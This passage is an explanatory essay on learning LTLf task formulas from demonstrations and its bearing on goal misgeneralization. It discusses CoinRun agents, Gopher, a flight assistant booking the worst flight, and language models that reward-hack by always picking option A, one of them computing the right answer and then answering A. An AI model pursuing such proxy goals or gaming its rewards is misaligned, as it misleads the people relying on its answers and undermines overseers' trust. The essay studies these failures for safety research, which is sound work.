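The same example shows that disagreement among candidates is a poor warning sign. Some candidate in this class rejects every run of five or more steps, so a robot that asked for help whenever any candidate rejected a run would ask about every run of that length. The robot needs weights on the candidates, or a smaller class, to tell serious rejections from accidental ones.

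The conjunction also gives no guidance after an accident, whereas a vote among the formulas can still rank the robot's options. If someone spills water under the robot, nothing it does next can satisfy both G(w → F d) and G(w → ¬F d), so the conjunction is false for every option.

Candidate formulas can conflict from the start if they come from experts who disagree or from a method that tolerates faulty demonstrations. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 forbid visiting a location, and a third with a probability of 0.8 requires it. A robot that satisfies as many formulas as possible follows the two unlikely ones and avoids the location, while one that weighs the formulas by probability visits it.

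### Positions in between

A learner can keep a posterior, which is a probability for each candidate formula given the data, and use it to choose questions as well as plans. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah and colleagues have the robot perform the run whose chance of being acceptable is closest to 50%, then ask the teacher to judge it. In simulations, this learner ended up about as confident as one that received the same total number of runs, all as demonstrations, but it came closer to the true formula. The researchers suggest that near-identical demonstrations make a learner sure of a formula that is too strict.

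They also had 27 people teach a robot to set a table. Each person gave two demonstrations and answered three questions. The robot then planned by a weighted vote among its candidate formulas and made no mistakes in its test runs, although its most probable formula was the true one for only 16 of the 27 people. The robot could therefore behave well without having identified the task, but the study doesn't show how often it would have failed by committing to its most probable formula.

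A shortlist takes less computation than a full posterior, but its formulas should differ in what they allow, since equivalent formulas add nothing. Aineto and Scala in effect use a list of two, one from each boundary. Plans that satisfy the strict model always work, though the planner may find none even when a working plan exists. If the planner finds no plan that satisfies the weak model, the goal is unreachable, but a plan it does find may fail. In their experiments, having both models helped the agent earlier in learning, because failures can be used to refine the weak model. A learner with only successes benefits only from the strict model, since its weak boundary is `true` and never rules out a plan.

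The option that takes the least work is to commit to one formula and record which others it stands for. For the parcel robot, the record might include that it learned F d in a building with no wet floors, always starting without a parcel, and that F(p ∧ F d) and F(p ∧ F d) ∧ G ¬w are equivalent to F d there. Before the robot starts work in a new building, a program can repeat the search for a separating run on the new map. If it finds none, the commitment is still harmless with respect to those formulas. In the building with the wet corridor, it would find a delivery across the wet floor, and someone could judge that run before the robot tries it. The record should also include formulas that the demonstrations failed to separate from F d only because of the demonstrator's habits, such as F d ∧ G(d → ¬X true).

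For most robots, the best compromise seems to be to give the planner the single formula it needs and store a few hundred alternatives, which take up almost no memory. The program should compare all the candidates it can before narrowing the set to those few hundred, because Roy and Huang's shortlists often left out the target formula.

None of these methods can detect a requirement that the language cannot express. If the robot had no sensor for wet floors, no formula in the version space would refer to them, and every candidate that accepts a delivery through the dry corridor would accept the same sequence of recorded steps through the wet one. Because the candidates would agree, the robot would drive into the water without asking.

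## What this shows about goals that generalize wrongly

A robot that learned F d in a dry building would carry parcels straight through the water in a wet one. Reinforcement learning researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The definition includes competence because an agent that gets stuck or moves at random usually does less harm than one that plans well for the wrong goal.

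### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goals that generalize wrongly. One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. The researchers trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

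In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues showed that the failure isn't limited to reinforcement learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher first replied, "What's 6?" They describe the feedback in such cases as underspecified rather than incorrect, and the same is true of a set of successful demonstrations.

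### Later results

Language models can also misgeneralize even when every reward in training is correct. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned math problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on versions where the right answer was always option A. A model earned the same reward whether it solved the problem or just chose A. On new questions with the options shuffled, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy.

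Further training with shuffled options only partly repaired some of the models. After 200 steps of this training, the models from two Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects, although that test had only 50 questions.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how many training levels need to distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. A level is distinguishing if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average is within α of the best possible. Training that accepts any agent within ε of the best average can therefore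 accept this one if α is at most ε.

One remedy for goals that generalize wrongly is to train on the levels where the agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best achievable score, is highest. If its regret is at most ε on every level, its average score is within ε of the best achievable on any mixture of those levels, including the mixture it encounters after training.

They tested this in three maze games. When levels were drawn at random, the agent pursued the right goal only once about 10% of them were distinguishing in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. The 2% that helped in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. In one of the games that needed 10%, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. But they could replay a distinguishing level only if it had come up or the program could create it by editing other levels. In the most complex game, one regret-based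 method did worse than drawing levels at random because it estimated the best achievable scores poorly.

### A small CoinRun in LTLf

CoinRun resembles formula learning if we treat the training levels as demonstrations, the candidate goals as formulas consistent with them, and the changed level as an environment that distinguishes between those formulas. The closest precedent is an example by Shah, Varma and colleagues in which an assistant learns to book flights. It searches for weights on cost, stops and night travel that explain a user's past choices. The user wants cheap daytime flights without stops, but the two recorded choices also fit weights that favor expensive night flights. The assistant finds those weights and books the worst available flight.

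As an example with temporal formulas, suppose a level has four floor squares in a row, numbered 0 to 3, and a ledge that the agent can reach only by jumping from square 1. The agent starts on square 0. At each step it waits, moves to a neighboring square, jumps onto the ledge or drops back from it. The proposition c is true when the agent is at the coin, and e is true when it is on square 3, the right-hand end. The intended goal is F c. In the training level the coin is on square 3, so c is true exactly when e is.

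Now suppose that a learner sees every possible run in the training level, failures included, with correct labels. If formulas can have up to three nodes, with no constants and negation only on propositions, six formulas with different meanings fit all the labels:

- F c and F e, which require the agent to reach the coin or the end
- X F c and X F e, which require it to do so after the first step
- ¬e U c, which requires it to reach the coin without visiting the end first
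- ¬c U e, which requires it to reach the end without touching the coin first

All six goals are equivalent on the training level, but an agent with the last one would avoid the coin if it were in the middle of the level.

If we move the coin to the ledge, the search for a separating run returns (∅, ∅, {c}), in which the agent takes the coin and stops. This run satisfies F c but not F e. The CoinRun agents typically produced the run (∅, ∅, ∅, {e}), which satisfies F e but not F c. A run that visits the end and then the coin separates F c from ¬e U c. Only X F c is still equivalent to F c on this level, and a level where the agent starts on the coin separates those two. Two new levels are enough to identify F c among the six.

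We can also compute which coin positions would expose an agent that has learned to run to the end:

| Position of the coin | Are F c and F e equivalent? | Can the agent reach the end and miss the coin? |
|---|---|---|
| Square 3 (training) | yes | no |
| Square 0, 1 or 2 | no | no |
| Ledge | no | yes |

A coin on square 1 separates the two formulas, because the agent can take it and stop. But an agent that always runs to the end picks up that coin on the way and earns the full reward. Only the ledge level is distinguishing in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' sense. A designer could therefore try the coin on every square of the floor without ever penalizing an agent for having the wrong goal.

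Among the rivals, F c and F e tie for shortest, and Roy and Huang's learner breaks such ties by a fixed textual order. If that order is alphabetical, it picks F c, but it would pick F e, the wrong goal, if we had labeled the coin z. A learner that selects the strictest formula would choose neither, because each has a stricter rival on the list. Chance satisfaction rates don't distinguish the formulas either, because all six have the same rate in the training level.

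### What carries over to neural networks

The comparison is an analogy. None of these experiments tested whether any of the rules for choosing among formulas also determines which goal a network learns. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer. It taught language models one formal language and tested them on five others at increasing distances from it, and the models did well only on the nearest. That result shows how far learning spreads, but it doesn't show which language a model learns when several fit its training data.

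#### Failures and rare evidence

Reinforcement learning includes failures as well as successes. An agent that stands still gets no reward, so trivial goals such as `true` are not a serious problem. The ambiguity in CoinRun comes from the narrow range of training situations, and it would remain even if every run were labeled as a success or failure. The result about formulas that are equivalent relative to an environment therefore also applies to reinforcement learning.

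A formula learner discards a formula after one contradiction, but training a network is less strict. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields for protection, in episodes of 25 steps. Monsters were almost always present during those steps, so collecting shields was a good strategy. The agent was rewarded for apples but never for shields, so it had evidence that shields were not the goal. Yet in episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. The conclusion that one separating run is enough therefore does not carry over to networks, because separating situations have to come up often enough to affect the agent's average score.

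#### What networks prefer

The two CoinRun goals have formulas of the same length, yet the agents learned to run to the end. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favor goals that depend on simpler features or that give more frequent feedback. In one of their mazes, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that color mattered more than shape.

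Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze and found a more complicated explanation. Digital images store yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either color channel. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, some agents preferred the line and others the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed.

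Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape tended to matter more than color in their mazes. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects. They scored every object for each agent, and in about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Goals from a first stage of training also persisted through a second stage, and reversing the order could significantly change an agent's final preferences. Early training can matter for language models too. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* cites a finding by Tice and colleagues that training on documents about misaligned AI increases misaligned behavior.

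A calculation by Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, suggests how a small initial leaning could decide the outcome. They model a network as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight wᵢ and training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward R̄. If policies i and j both earn the highest reward r\*, the logarithm of wᵢ/wⱼ changes at the rate

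(wᵢ − wⱼ)(r\* − R̄).

The policy that starts ahead therefore pulls further ahead as long as some worse policy still has any weight. Suppose "run to the end" starts with 30% of the weight, "take the coin" with 20%, and a policy that earns nothing with 50%. By the time the third policy is down to 1%, the other two have about 82% and 17%. Updating by Bayes' rule would have left them near 60% and 40%, because the rewards favor neither. In this model, training makes the network's preference much more one-sided than the evidence justifies.

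Barzdukas and colleagues also built a language model that mixed two policies. One answered questions labeled A and refused questions labeled B, and the other did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labeled A raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero. This shows that training can select among policies a model already has, but it doesn't show that ordinary models contain competing policies, because the researchers built both into this one.

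A network's inductive biases can also favor the intended goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues found that CoinRun agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect coins anywhere. The goal "take the coin if it is in the last fifth, and otherwise run to the end" would have fitted that training equally well. So something besides the data still determines which of the fitting goals a network learns, but formula length doesn't predict which one. Researchers have to measure these biases for each kind of network and training history.

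#### Features nobody listed

The small model starts with two propositions, c and e, so we can list every rival goal up to a given size. A CoinRun agent sees only pixels, and the researchers guessed that it had learned to reach the right-hand end. It could also have learned to reach the wall, because the coin always lay beside one. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. A formula learner that had only c and e could not have expressed the difference between reaching the wall and reaching the right-hand end.

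Building a level to separate two suspected goals works for networks. The guarantee that no rival goal remains does not carry over, because it covers only goals that someone can express in the chosen vocabulary. This also limits tests before deployment in practice, and it makes causal confusion in imitation learning hard to detect.

#### Agents without a single goal

A network need not contain anything like a formula, or even one consistent goal. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated how promising each situation was. The estimates were highest just before the wall, but the part that chose actions kept moving the agent through it. One of the Qwen models trained by Mishra and colleagues correctly calculated a price difference of $2, which was option D, but then answered A.

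Shah, Varma and colleagues allow for this by defining a goal as any task that the agent's behavior performs well in a given setting, so several goals can fit the same agent. Formulas can describe such goals, and the results about separating runs still apply because they concern only which runs satisfy which formula. But inspecting a network won't necessarily reveal a formula that predicts what it will do in every new level.

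Keeping the alternatives is also harder with neural networks. A program can store the six CoinRun formulas and check each one on a new level, but ordinary training produces one network. Shah, Varma and colleagues suggest training several networks, or using methods that represent many at once, and asking a person when the networks' outputs differ. They warn that acting only when all the outputs match may be too cautious, as it is for a robot that keeps every consistent formula. With networks, this rule can also be too lax, because if they have all learned to run to the end of the level, their outputs will match and the agent will run past the coin.
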